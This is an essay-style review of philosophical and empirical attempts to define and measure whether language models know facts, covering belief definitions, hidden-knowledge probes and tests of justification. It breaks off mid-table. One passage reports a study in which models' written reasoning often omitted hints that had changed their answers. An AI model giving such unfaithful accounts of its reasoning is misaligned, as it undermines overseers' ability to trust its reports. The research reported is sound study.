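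Sartwell can still exclude lucky guesses, because he doesn't count a guess as a belief. He requires a belief to belong to a system of beliefs. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. In the passage Fierro and colleagues quote, he writes that he can't both believe the conjecture and "fail to have any related beliefs". They conclude from this that a model must believe everything that follows from p.

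The requirement is much stronger than the one in the passage. Sartwell asks for some related beliefs, whereas closure requires all the consequences, and there are infinitely many. For example, "Platypuses are mammals" implies "Platypuses are mammals or Napoleon was Danish". It also implies every theorem of logic, so the definition brings back the problem of logical omniscience. No finite system can satisfy the definition, because all but a finite number of the consequences are too long for the system to read, so neither models nor people would know anything.

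In practice, Fierro and colleagues recommend testing a large sample of consequences, which is feasible but does not test the definition as they state it. Kassner and colleagues came closer to the definition by adding a "belief bank" to a model, which stores the model's answers and searches for the assignment of "true" and "false" that best satisfies a set of weighted consistency rules. The belief bank also covers only sampled consequences, and it can leave some conflicts unresolved.

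Another difficulty is that few interesting consequences follow from p alone. "Platypuses have hair" follows from "Platypuses are mammals" only if we add the premise that mammals have hair. A model that gets the question about hair wrong may believe that platypuses are mammals but not that mammals have hair.

Some philosophers even deny that knowledge requires belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Colin Radford's case of Albert, who thinks he is guessing on a history quiz. He correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 and gets most of the other questions right. Radford concludes that Albert learned the date and still knows it, although he doesn't believe it. Others reply that Albert has a tacit belief, or that he doesn't know the date. A model is in a similar position if it gives "1603" a probability of 0.3 and every other year at most 0.02. Its confidence in 1603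 is low, though much higher than in any other year, and Fierro and colleagues don't say how high it must be to count as belief.

### Whether a small model knows that platypuses are mammals

To illustrate the tests, Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama 3 8B Instruct with the randomness in its output switched off. It answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers seem to support this argument:

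1. No mammal lays eggs.
2. Platypuses lay eggs.
3. Therefore, platypuses are not mammals.

The model believes the premises, and the conclusion contradicts "Platypuses are mammals". Fierro and colleagues therefore say that, if knowledge is defined as true belief with closure, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals.

But the first premise is not quite what the model wrote. "Mammals do not lay eggs" can be a universal claim:

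for every x, if x is a mammal, then x does not lay eggs.

It can also be a generalisation that allows exceptions, like "Dogs have four legs", which a three-legged dog doesn't refute. Only the universal claim makes the argument valid. If the model meant the generalisation, its answers are consistent, and they give no reason to deny that it knows.

The model's other replies favour reading its claim as a generalisation. When asked to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals, it wrote that they lay eggs instead of bearing live young "like most other mammals", and that they belong to the monotremes, a group of egg-laying mammals. But when asked what a mammal is, it listed live birth as a key characteristic and mentioned no exception. A tester could have asked directly whether any mammal lays eggs. If the model had answered "no", it would really have contradicted itself.

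Whether the model knows that "Mammals do not lay eggs" depends less on how one reads the sentence when knowledge is defined by predictive accuracy. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model knows it in this sense, because the sentence is true in most cases. Even a model that took it as a universal claim would predict correctly for nearly every mammal, since the only mammals that lay eggs are the platypus and the echidnas.

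### Justified true belief

The proposed test for the justified-true-belief definition requires that the model be confident of the truth and that the tester either trace the belief to training data that plainly states it or find reasoning that derives it from established facts. Llama passed because its step-by-step explanation correctly listed features that platypuses share with other mammals, such as fur and milk. Its answer about egg-laying mammals didn't count against it, since this definition doesn't require the model's beliefs to be consistent.

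Fierro and colleagues mention several existing methods that could supply the justification: step-by-step reasoning, answers that cite sources, methods that identify which training documents influenced an answer, and the probabilities of a calibrated model.

However, the formal definition replaces justification with partial interpretability, which is a different property. If engineers trace a model's answer to a rule of always choosing the first option listed, its inference is fully interpretable, but the belief has no justification. Conversely, externalists would say that a process nobody can interpret may still justify a belief if it is reliable. The test is better than the definition here because it checks whether the reasoning steps are correct. But an explanation that the model writes on request may not be what led it to give the same answer in another conversation. Gettier's cases, in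 which a justified belief is true only by luck, would also pass the test.

Nozick is also an odd philosopher to cite for this definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defended a sensitivity condition in 1981, under which someone who knows p would not have believed p if it had been false. Fierro and colleagues write that Gettier challenged Nozick's definition, but Gettier's paper appeared in 1963, 18 years earlier. The encyclopedia adds that the justified-true-belief analysis was first stated explicitly by its twentieth-century critics. The misattribution affects testing, because a tester applying Nozick's condition would check what the model would believe if the facts were different, not what reasons it can give.

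### Knowledge as basic

Williamson denies that knowledge consists of belief plus further conditions. Wright (2017) explains in *The Variability of Knows* that this view gained influence because philosophers had failed to repair the traditional definition after Gettier. Williamson calls knowledge "prime", meaning that it is a basic state of mind that no correct analysis can break into parts. He explains belief in terms of knowledge instead. Roughly, to believe that the tree ahead is a sequoia is to treat that claim as if one knew it.

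Fierro and colleagues take this to mean that a thinker has a store of known propositions. In the extreme version, the whole model is the store, so it knows whatever it outputs. In a more interesting version, the store is a distinct component. Some researchers have built extra layers to serve as the store, but as of 2024 Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had found such a component in an ordinary model. They advise testers to use other definitions, because otherwise "knows" would mean little more than "asserts".

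This criticism doesn't apply to Williamson's own view. By calling knowledge basic, he means that nobody can define it in simpler terms, which implies nothing about where or how the mind stores information. The image of a box of known propositions owes more to Fodor, whom Fierro and colleagues also cite. Their formal version also drops the axiom that whatever is known is true, which Williamson accepts. They describe his view as relativist, perhaps because the essay they rely on, *Knowledge, context, and the agent's point of view* (2005), opens with relativism about truth.

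A tester who agrees with Williamson can still show that a model lacks knowledge. Williamson accepts that knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. If a model's answer is false, or could easily have been false, the model doesn't know it. But no checklist could establish that a model does know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson thinks we may have to decide whether someone knows before we can decide whether their belief was safe.

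### Intellectual virtue

Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue. Such an act imitates what people who care about the truth would do, and it reaches the truth for that reason. She imagines a judge who follows an impeccable procedure, motivated only by justice, but finds the wrong man guilty because the evidence is fabricated. Someone has secretly swapped that man for the real killer, so the judge still sentences the right person. The judge acted well but reached the right result by accident, so this was not an act of virtue in Zagzebski's sense.

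The version for language models counts this case as knowledge. It requires that p be true, that the model believe p and that only truthfulness motivate the cause of the belief. The judge's belief that the defendant is guilty meets the corresponding conditions. The version omits Zagzebski's requirement that the thinker succeed because of the virtue. The word "only" is also too strict, since a scientist who wants a prize as well as the truth can still make a discovery and know it.

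Fierro and colleagues propose two tests. If the belief comes from training data, the tester traces it to a document that contains p and uses a probe to check whether the model distinguishes reliable training data from unreliable. If the belief should come from a reliable passage in the prompt, the tester examines the model's internal processing to confirm that the model used the passage. The first test improves on the one for justified true belief, which a model could pass by repeating a statement from a satirical website. But a model might distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones without this affecting whether it believes p, so the tester would also have to show that it does.

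Current practice comes closest to this definition when researchers separate recall from guessing. Biran and colleagues, for example, discarded facts that a model could predict even without critical parts of the question, because those correct answers were probably guesses. Fierro and colleagues concede that once testers look for concrete signs of virtue, the definition may coincide with justified true belief.

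### Predictive accuracy

Fierro and colleagues take from Austin the idea that to know something is to be able to make correct and relevant assertions about it. Their test checks the consequences of p, as in the test for true belief with closure, but only the relevant ones, and it tolerates some failures. In an appendix they suggest a threshold:

P(M believes q | p implies q) > 0.95.

If a tester checks 40 relevant consequences, a model that believes 39 of them passes and one that believes 36 fails.

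This version makes more sense than the main definition, which requires it to be probable that the model has closed true belief in p. Taken literally, the main definition again requires the model to believe every consequence of p, which is impossible. It would also rule out Llama's knowledge about platypuses, which Fierro and colleagues say meets the predictive accuracy definition but not the closed true belief definition.

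Researchers already run tests of this kind on edited models. If they edit a model to say that Lionel Messi plays for a different football team, they also check whether it changes its answers about the league he plays in and the country where he lives. Fierro and colleagues suggest testing unedited models the same way. The result depends on which consequences the tester counts as relevant. A zoologist would include egg-laying in a test about platypuses, while someone writing a quiz for young children might not.

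### What philosophers and computer scientists think

For a survey published in 2024, Fierro and colleagues recruited 105 respondents through mailing lists, research groups and personal contacts. Of these, 50.4% were philosophers and 36.2% were computer scientists. Respondents read a story in which forensic and DNA evidence establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated informal versions of the five definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

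The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers, 62% of whom accepted it by choosing 4 or 5, as did 57% of the computer scientists. For justified true belief, the figures were 47% and 57%. The groups differed more over true belief, which 52% of the computer scientists accepted and 49% of the philosophers rejected by choosing 1 or 2. Among philosophers, 60% rejected predictive accuracy, while the computer scientists were divided on it. Knowledge as basic was the least popular, rejected by 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. This version differs so much from Williamson's view that the result doesn't show that respondents reject his view.

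Respondents also said whether language models have knowledge now and whether they could in theory. The rest were undecided or objected to the question.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Can they have knowledge in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

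Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, but that question also covered animals. Among philosophers, 33% wanted a different definition of knowledge for non-humans and 30% wanted the same one. Among computer scientists, the figures were 44% and 34%.

Fierro and colleagues suggest that people disagree about whether models know things because they define knowledge slightly differently. Many computer scientists preferred to define it as mere true belief, which fits this explanation. But these comparisons are between groups, so they don't show that the people who preferred that definition were the ones who credited models with knowledge. The computer scientists also reported understanding language models better, which could have affected their answers regardless of how they defined knowledge. The sample was also small. The 11% of philosophers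 who said that models know amounts to about six people, and they were judging the models of 2024.

### Tacit knowledge

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that models can have *tacit knowledge*, a notion that the philosopher Martin Davies developed for neural networks in 1990. It requires more than conforming to a rule but less than explicit knowledge. A program has explicit knowledge that Paris is the capital of France if it stores that statement and looks it up when asked. A network conforms to a rule if its answers match the rule, whatever produces them. Conformity is a weak condition because several rules can match the same answers. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform to both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat".

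Tacit knowledge requires that answers related in meaning also have a common cause. Budding illustrates Davies's three conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

- *Semantic description*: the network's inputs and outputs stand for things, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- *Causal systematicity*: one internal mechanism produces the answer to every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and another does so for the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each prompt separately would give the same answers but fail this condition.
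- *Syntactic structure*: inputs with the same meaning share a feature that activates the right mechanism.

Causal systematicity distinguishes a model that forms one estimate of a patient's risk from a model with 16 separate response patterns that happen to agree.

Davies himself thought that networks of this kind fail the last condition. A network's activations for the word "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single feature is common to all the inputs about coffee. Budding proposes a weaker condition, which requires only that similar inputs have similar activations. That is reasonable if similar activations do lead to the same mechanism, which researchers have to establish by experiment.

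The main evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in an early language model in 2022. They disrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which brought it back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then changed the weights in one of these layers so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to most rewordings of the prompt and left most unrelated facts alone. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, a single edit should have changed only one answer.

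Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other parts of the model worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Meng and colleagues' edit also takes effect at the last word of the subject's name, here "Tower", so it would probably affect any prompt that contains the name. A harder test would use prompts that identify the tower without naming it or mentioning Paris, such as "the iron landmark built for the 1889 world's fair".

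None of Davies's conditions requires truth. After the edit, the model could meet all of them for the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, which nobody can know because it is false. Without a truth condition, tacit knowledge is closer to belief than to knowledge under the other definitions. Budding acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether to call it knowledge, and leaves open whether models have knowledge in any stronger sense.

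In 2024, the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed that language models have another kind of knowledge, *instrumental knowledge*, which a model gains by using next-word generation as a tool. They contrast it with the worldly knowledge that people have, and ask how far a language model can recover worldly knowledge by building structured models of the world.

### Simulated knowledge

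Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, keep the traditional definition for people and argue that language models meet none of its three conditions. In their view, models have no beliefs because belief is a mental state, which machines lack. Models also fail the justification condition, because a model's step-by-step explanation describes how it formed an answer but doesn't show that the answer is right. They fail the truth condition because they rely on correlations in text and have no contact with the facts. Krzanowski and Lipińska therefore introduce a separate category, *knowledgeS*, short for simulated knowledge. It consists of patterns left by human writers in the training text, and its standard is internal consistency instead of agreement with the facts.

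The argument about truth confuses the truth of a proposition with a thinker's ability to track or evaluate truth. The truth condition concerns the proposition, and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true whoever writes it. The thinker's ability belongs under justification, or under a further condition on knowledge. The argument about belief assumes that no pattern of behaviour could be enough for belief, which interpretationists deny. On justification, Krzanowski and Lipińska grant that reliabilism could allow machines to have knowledge, but they set aside alternatives to the traditional definition.

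The paper's new category, "knowledgeS", is also hard to apply. In the paper's summary, the term means the text that models produce, but in a later section it means the correlations inside the models. In either sense, a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital has knowledgeS just as much as one that names Canberra, because both answers come from patterns in text. The category may discourage people from treating a chatbot as an oracle, but they can't use it to tell which answers to rely on.

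## Defining knowledge as ranking right answers above wrong ones

The five definitions that Fierro and colleagues took from epistemology don't specify what to compute. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that does. On this definition, a model knows a fact to the extent that it scores right answers above wrong ones.

They had three reasons for not relying on a single reply. The reply can change with the wording of the question or the method of choosing tokens, so it's unclear which reply to judge. A model that picks the most likely token at each step can miss the answer it gives the highest overall probability. And a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City", but a single reply can't show whether it does.

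### Counting pairs

To apply the definition to a fact, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a tester needs

- every wording of the question,
- every right answer, including different names for the same city,
- every plausible wrong answer, which means names of other things of the same type (here, other cities), and
- a scoring method, which uses the model to give each answer a number.

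For one wording q of the question, the score is

K_q = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

The model's degree of knowledge, K, is the average of K_q over all wordings. The model has *perfect knowledge* of the fact, written K* = 1, if it ranks every pair correctly in every wording. Otherwise, K* = 0.

Suppose the tester scores answers with P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. The right answers "Canberra" and "Canberra, ACT" get 0.5 and 0.2, while the wrong answers "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth" get 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. This makes six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. "Canberra, ACT" scores below "Sydney", but the other five pairs are ranked correctly, so K_q is 5/6, or about 0.83. Now suppose a probe on the model's activations gives the right answers 0.9 and 0.6 and the wrong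 ones 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. It ranks all six pairs correctly, so K_q is 1.

The model therefore has a different degree of knowledge under each scoring method. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if its average K is higher with a score computed from its activations than with any score computed from its output probabilities, by a margin large enough to rule out chance. In the example, K_q is 20% higher with the probe (1) than with P(True) (5/6).

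The word "any" makes the definition demanding, because nobody can try every possible way of computing a score from output probabilities. A study can therefore show only that a probe beats the output-based scores it was compared with.

### What the study found

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions were about a person's spouse, a book's author, the company that makes a product or the label that represents a musician. Such questions have one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where it hadn't come up. They compared a linear probe with three output-based scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

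The probe gave a higher average K than the best output-based score for every model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These percentages compare average K, so they don't mean the models knew 40% more facts than they could express. P(True) was always the best output-based score, so the models could often judge an answer to be correct even when they were unlikely to produce it.

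For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe still scored it above every wrong answer. An answer with a probability of 0.003 would be missing from 1,000 samples only about 5% of the time, so most of these answers must have had very low probabilities. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 0.01 and to have perfect knowledge according to the probe.

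The table shows Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
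| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma would usually answer this question with "BMW", but it has perfect knowledge of the answer when knowledge is measured by the probe's ranking.

This knowledge is of limited practical use. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to select among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates, but adding it requires already knowing the answer.

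The study used a single wording of each question because scoring a thousand answers per question already took a lot of compute. It therefore did not test the part of the definition that averages over wordings, and "perfect knowledge" in its results means perfect for one wording.

### Choosing and grading the answers

K depends heavily on which wrong answers count as plausible. If the tester in the Canberra example added ten obscure villages, each with a P(True) score of 0.01, the model would rank 25 of 26 pairs correctly. K_q would rise from 0.83 to 0.96 with no change in the model. Gekhman and colleagues avoided such easy candidates by taking the wrong answers from the model's own samples, such as "BMW" in the Volvo example.

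This makes the test harder, but each model is then tested on its own mistakes. A model whose mistakes are easy to reject can get a higher K than one whose mistakes are harder to reject, even if both could rank any fixed list of answers equally well. This problem affects comparisons of K across models, but not comparisons of two scoring methods on one model.

They also left out the roughly 8% of questions for which every sampled answer was right, since there were no wrong answers to rank. They note that one could instead set K to 1 for these questions, which would raise the average for every scoring method and so slightly reduce the relative gap.

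K_q also depends on which answers the grader accepts. Suppose a strict grader rejected "Volvo" as too vague, leaving "Volvo Buses" as the only right answer. Gemma's K_q would fall from 3/8 to 0 when measured by the probability of generating each answer, but rise from 5/8 to 4/5 when measured by P(True). The probe would still rank every pair correctly, but its relative lead over P(True) would shrink from 60% to 25%.

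Gekhman and colleagues used a larger model from a different family, Qwen2.5 14B, as the grader and checked 1,080 of its decisions by hand. The grader was more than 99% accurate, though most decisions were easy. About 9% of the answers it accepted for questions about manufacturers were wrong. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer would have missed between 60% and 81% of the right answers, depending on the type of question. Perfect knowledge is especially sensitive to grading errors, because one mislabelled answer can change K* from 1 to 0, so they treat K as their main measure.

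### Whether the probe reads knowledge or learns it

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of what it appears to find in a model may come from its own training. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test questions, so it could not have learned a test answer, such as who makes the Volvo B58, from its training examples.

They also trained the probe only on questions that the model normally answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one that they got by sampling more randomly. A model gives most of its right answers on familiar subjects and most of its wrong ones on unfamiliar subjects, so a probe trained on a mixture of these could learn to detect familiar subjects, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

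The probe could still have learned general hints about which answers tend to be right. Both right answers in the table repeat the word "Volvo" from the question, so a probe that favoured answers repeating words from the question would also have put them first. Unlike P(True) and the other output-based scores, the probe was trained on labelled answers, which gives it an advantage. A fairer comparison would include a classifier trained on the same examples but limited to the text of the question and answer.

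Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, used a control of this kind. They had small models write conclusions to logical arguments and tried to predict which conclusions were correct. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and completeness, gave an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot from the text alone.

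In another experiment, Qwen3 0.6B judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The gap between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" also separated them, with an AUC of 0.887. The scores favoured "YES" so strongly that this difference never showed in the model's answers. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

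Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output scores. This is a good objection to studies that compare a probe with a model's written answers. It is a weaker objection to Gekhman and colleagues, because K depends only on how a method ranks the answers, and moving a cut-off doesn't change the ranking. Villuri and colleagues' comparison of the probe's ranking with the output ranking is more relevant to K. The probe's AUC was higher by 0.076 for the smallest model, but by only 0.010 at 4 billion parameters and 0.008 at 8 billion. If the same happened with factual questions, large models would have little hidden knowledge, but recalling who wrote a book is a different task from checking an argument whose premises are in the prompt.

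*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also reports small gains from adding activations to a combination of output-based signals. The AUC for detecting errors rose by 0.0016 to 0.0596, depending on the model and task. These gains are much less striking than a 40% gap in K, partly because the output signals alone were already nearly perfect on one task.

### A model's own activations and another model's

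If models have private information about whether they are right, a probe should predict a model's correctness better from that model's own activations than from another model's. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe used only the activations for a question to predict whether a given model would answer it correctly.

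On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this was because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that can predict one model's success can mostly predict another's. They therefore looked at the questions that only one of the two models got right, where a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it came from each model's own recall of facts.

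This supports the small advantage that Kadavath and colleagues found when models predicted their own success, and makes it less likely that the probes detect only question difficulty. But the effect is small. In a version of the test that added Qwen3 32B, the advantage on two of the three factual question sets was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUC, averaged over layers. The reported figures imply that the AUC for a model's own activations was only about 0.5 to 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

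*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about a subject, not whether what it recalls is true. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", and a model can use this association to say correctly that he studied in Chicago or wrongly that he was born there.

To identify errors of this second type, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output changed. If the output changed more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as *associated*. Otherwise they classed it as *unassociated*, as when a model invents a birthplace for someone it has no information about. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

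A probe on the last token distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.93, but the AUC was only 0.69 for associated errors. Output probabilities did no better than chance on the associated errors, at 0.49. When trained to decline questions, the model declined 82% of new questions of the unassociated type. When trained on the associated type, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type.

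Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, since Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for their resemblance to correct answers in one respect. They respond by showing that two other interventions, not used in the selection, also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways. And 0.69 is still well above chance, so the activations carry some information about truth even in the hard cases. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect them to carry little more. A model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its activations must contain that decision, but correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent. In the paper's tests, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt.

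None of these results directly refutes the finding of hidden knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues and Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, whereas K compares answers to the same question. A hard question or an unfamiliar subject affects all the candidate answers alike, so it can't explain why a probe ranks the right one first. Cheang and colleagues' argument does suggest looking for failures among wrong answers with a strong link to the subject. "BMW" is such an answer for the B58, and the probe ranked it below the right answer, but that is a single example. One could compute K separately for wrong answers with and without a strong link to the subject.

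### Evidence from newer and larger models

A probe requires activations, which outside researchers can't get from the leading closed models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, including Gekhman, 2026) therefore uses a test based only on replies. The team wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and put them to 13 models.

In their terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it can usually supply the fact when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. It *knows* the fact if it usually answers four questions about it correctly. Two follow the direction of the original text, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of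 them without reasoning first. When they reasoned first, they failed on 11 or 12%.

This supports the broader claim that models store facts they often fail to produce, but it also suggests that a model may readily produce a "hidden" fact in another context even when it can't produce it in answer to a question. Under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, the fact would still count as hidden if no output-based score ranked it correctly for the wordings of the question. Passages from Wikipedia may also make some answers easier to guess, though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts.

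Their results partly reduce the worry about using a single wording. In 104 comparisons, changing the wording had no significant effect on overall performance. But K applies to individual facts, and Faghih and colleagues found that grades on individual questions can change while average scores stay the same.

Researchers can examine more closely why right answers don't appear when they use open models. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models with up to 72 billion parameters the first token of the right answer and let them continue. Among answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. The first token is also a hint, since anyone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. To control for this, they compared right first tokens with wrong ones that suited the same type of answer and that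 the model had given about the same probability. Four models continued more confidently from the right token in 60 to 67% of cases, where chance is 50%.

In a further test, Llama 3.1 8B continued more confidently from the right start than from most alternatives, but usually less confidently than from its own wrong start. If a tester scored answers by this confidence, the model would often have a fairly high K but not perfect knowledge, because its own wrong answer would still rank above the right one.

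*Revealing economic facts* (2025) extends the comparison to language models with up to 70 billion parameters, including one trained to reason at length. Linear models fitted to the language models' activations often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language models' written answers did. Hidden knowledge in Gekhman and colleagues' sense requires beating the output probabilities as well as the written answers, so this result isn't yet evidence of it. We therefore don't know whether the 40% gap would appear in a much larger model.

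### What a ranking leaves out

The definition requires truth, because the tester decides in advance which answers are right, but it does not require belief. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, so it rated both right answers as probably wrong. They ranked first only because the other answers scored even lower. A person who thought every candidate was probably wrong would not believe any of them, even if she ranked them correctly.

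An interpretationist would judge by the model's behavior. Gemma says "BMW" about three times in four, and if it also relied on that answer elsewhere, such as when advising someone where to order spare parts, the best interpretation would be that it believes BMW makes the B58. A representationalist would ask whether the model uses the information that the probe found. Gekhman and colleagues did not test this by altering the activations. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the model is like the uncle in Levinstein and Herrmann's example, whose wrong forecasts let someone else work out the right ones.

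The definition also leaves out justification. Two models that ranked the answers the same way would have the same K, even if one learned a book's author from a library catalogue and the other from an unreliable website. Gekhman and colleagues also leave out related facts, such as whether a model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France also places Paris in France. If knowledge were defined as true belief with closure, or as predictive accuracy, failing to place Paris in France could count against knowledge.

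A perfect ranking can also happen by luck. In the Volvo example, which has two right answers and four wrong ones, a random scorer can place the right answers in 15 equally likely ways. Only one of them puts both at the top, so the scorer would show "perfect knowledge" about 7% of the time. Longer lists of wrong answers make this much rarer, but they don't help when the ranking systematically depends on something unrelated to the fact. For example, a model that scores famous authors higher will give the right order whenever the right author is the most famous candidate.

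## Defining justification and ruling out luck

A belief is justified only if the believer has good grounds for it and holds it because of those grounds. A model that ranks the most famous author first will sometimes pick the right one, but fame is a poor reason to believe that an author wrote a particular book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who justifiably believes something that implies a further conclusion. If Arthur reaches that conclusion by wishful thinking, his belief in it isn't justified, even though he had good grounds for it. Philosophers call the missing connection between his belief and its grounds the *basing relation*.

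A test of justification therefore has to find something that supports the model's answer and show that the answer depends on it. The support could come from the model's stated reasons, the evidence in its context, its training data, or the reliability of the process that produced the answer.

### Reasons the model states

The most direct test of justification is to ask the model for its reasons and check whether they are true and support the answer. Fierro and colleagues' test for justified true belief accepts such explanations. The main problem with asking for reasons is that the model may have reached the answer another way.

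Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it in 39%. Freedman and Toni likewise found that when a model chose between drugs, the attribute it named as most important was often not the one that best explained its choice. Neither study gives a rate for ordinary conversation, because the researchers built the questions around an influence they could measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 are also old by the standards of late 2026.

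A stated reason can also be false. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model repeatedly make changes to improve a result and explain why each change should work. In one task, the model adjusted how a compiler translated a program to make the program run faster. In the other, it adjusted the settings used to train a neural network.

| Task | Change improved the result | Measurements agreed with the explanation |
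|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program | 72% | 41% |
| Training a neural network | 60% | 90% |

In one case, the model tried to speed up a program by reducing cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%, so something else must have caused the gain. In another case, the model correctly diagnosed why a network's training had become unstable, but its remedy raised the network's error from 0.77 to 1.17.

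Chacón Sartori concludes that language models lack a proper basing relation, since they can act rightly while giving a wrong explanation, and give a right explanation while acting wrongly. The figures do not establish this, because the test compares each explanation with measurements of the program or network, not with what led the model to act. An engineer who changes a program to reduce cache misses, and speeds it up by accident, still acted on her stated reason. She was wrong about how the change would work, so her success was lucky, and her false explanation can't justify a belief that the next change of this kind will also help. A test of basing would alter the stated reason, for instance by reversing a step in the written reasoning, and check whether the answer changed.

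### Evidence in the context

When the context contains a document or a search result, a tester can change that evidence and see whether the answer changes. The main failure is that a model can have good evidence, recognise how good it is, and still not use it.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) examined this with 500 invented scenarios and 13 models. In one part of the test, two sources disagreed about which of two claims was true. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim the model itself supported. They then swapped the sources' records and measured how much the model's choices changed. They also varied the order of the reports and whether several reports came from separate observations or a shared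 one. The table gives results for six models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, with effects in percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of exchanging records | Effect of separate observations | Effect of order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
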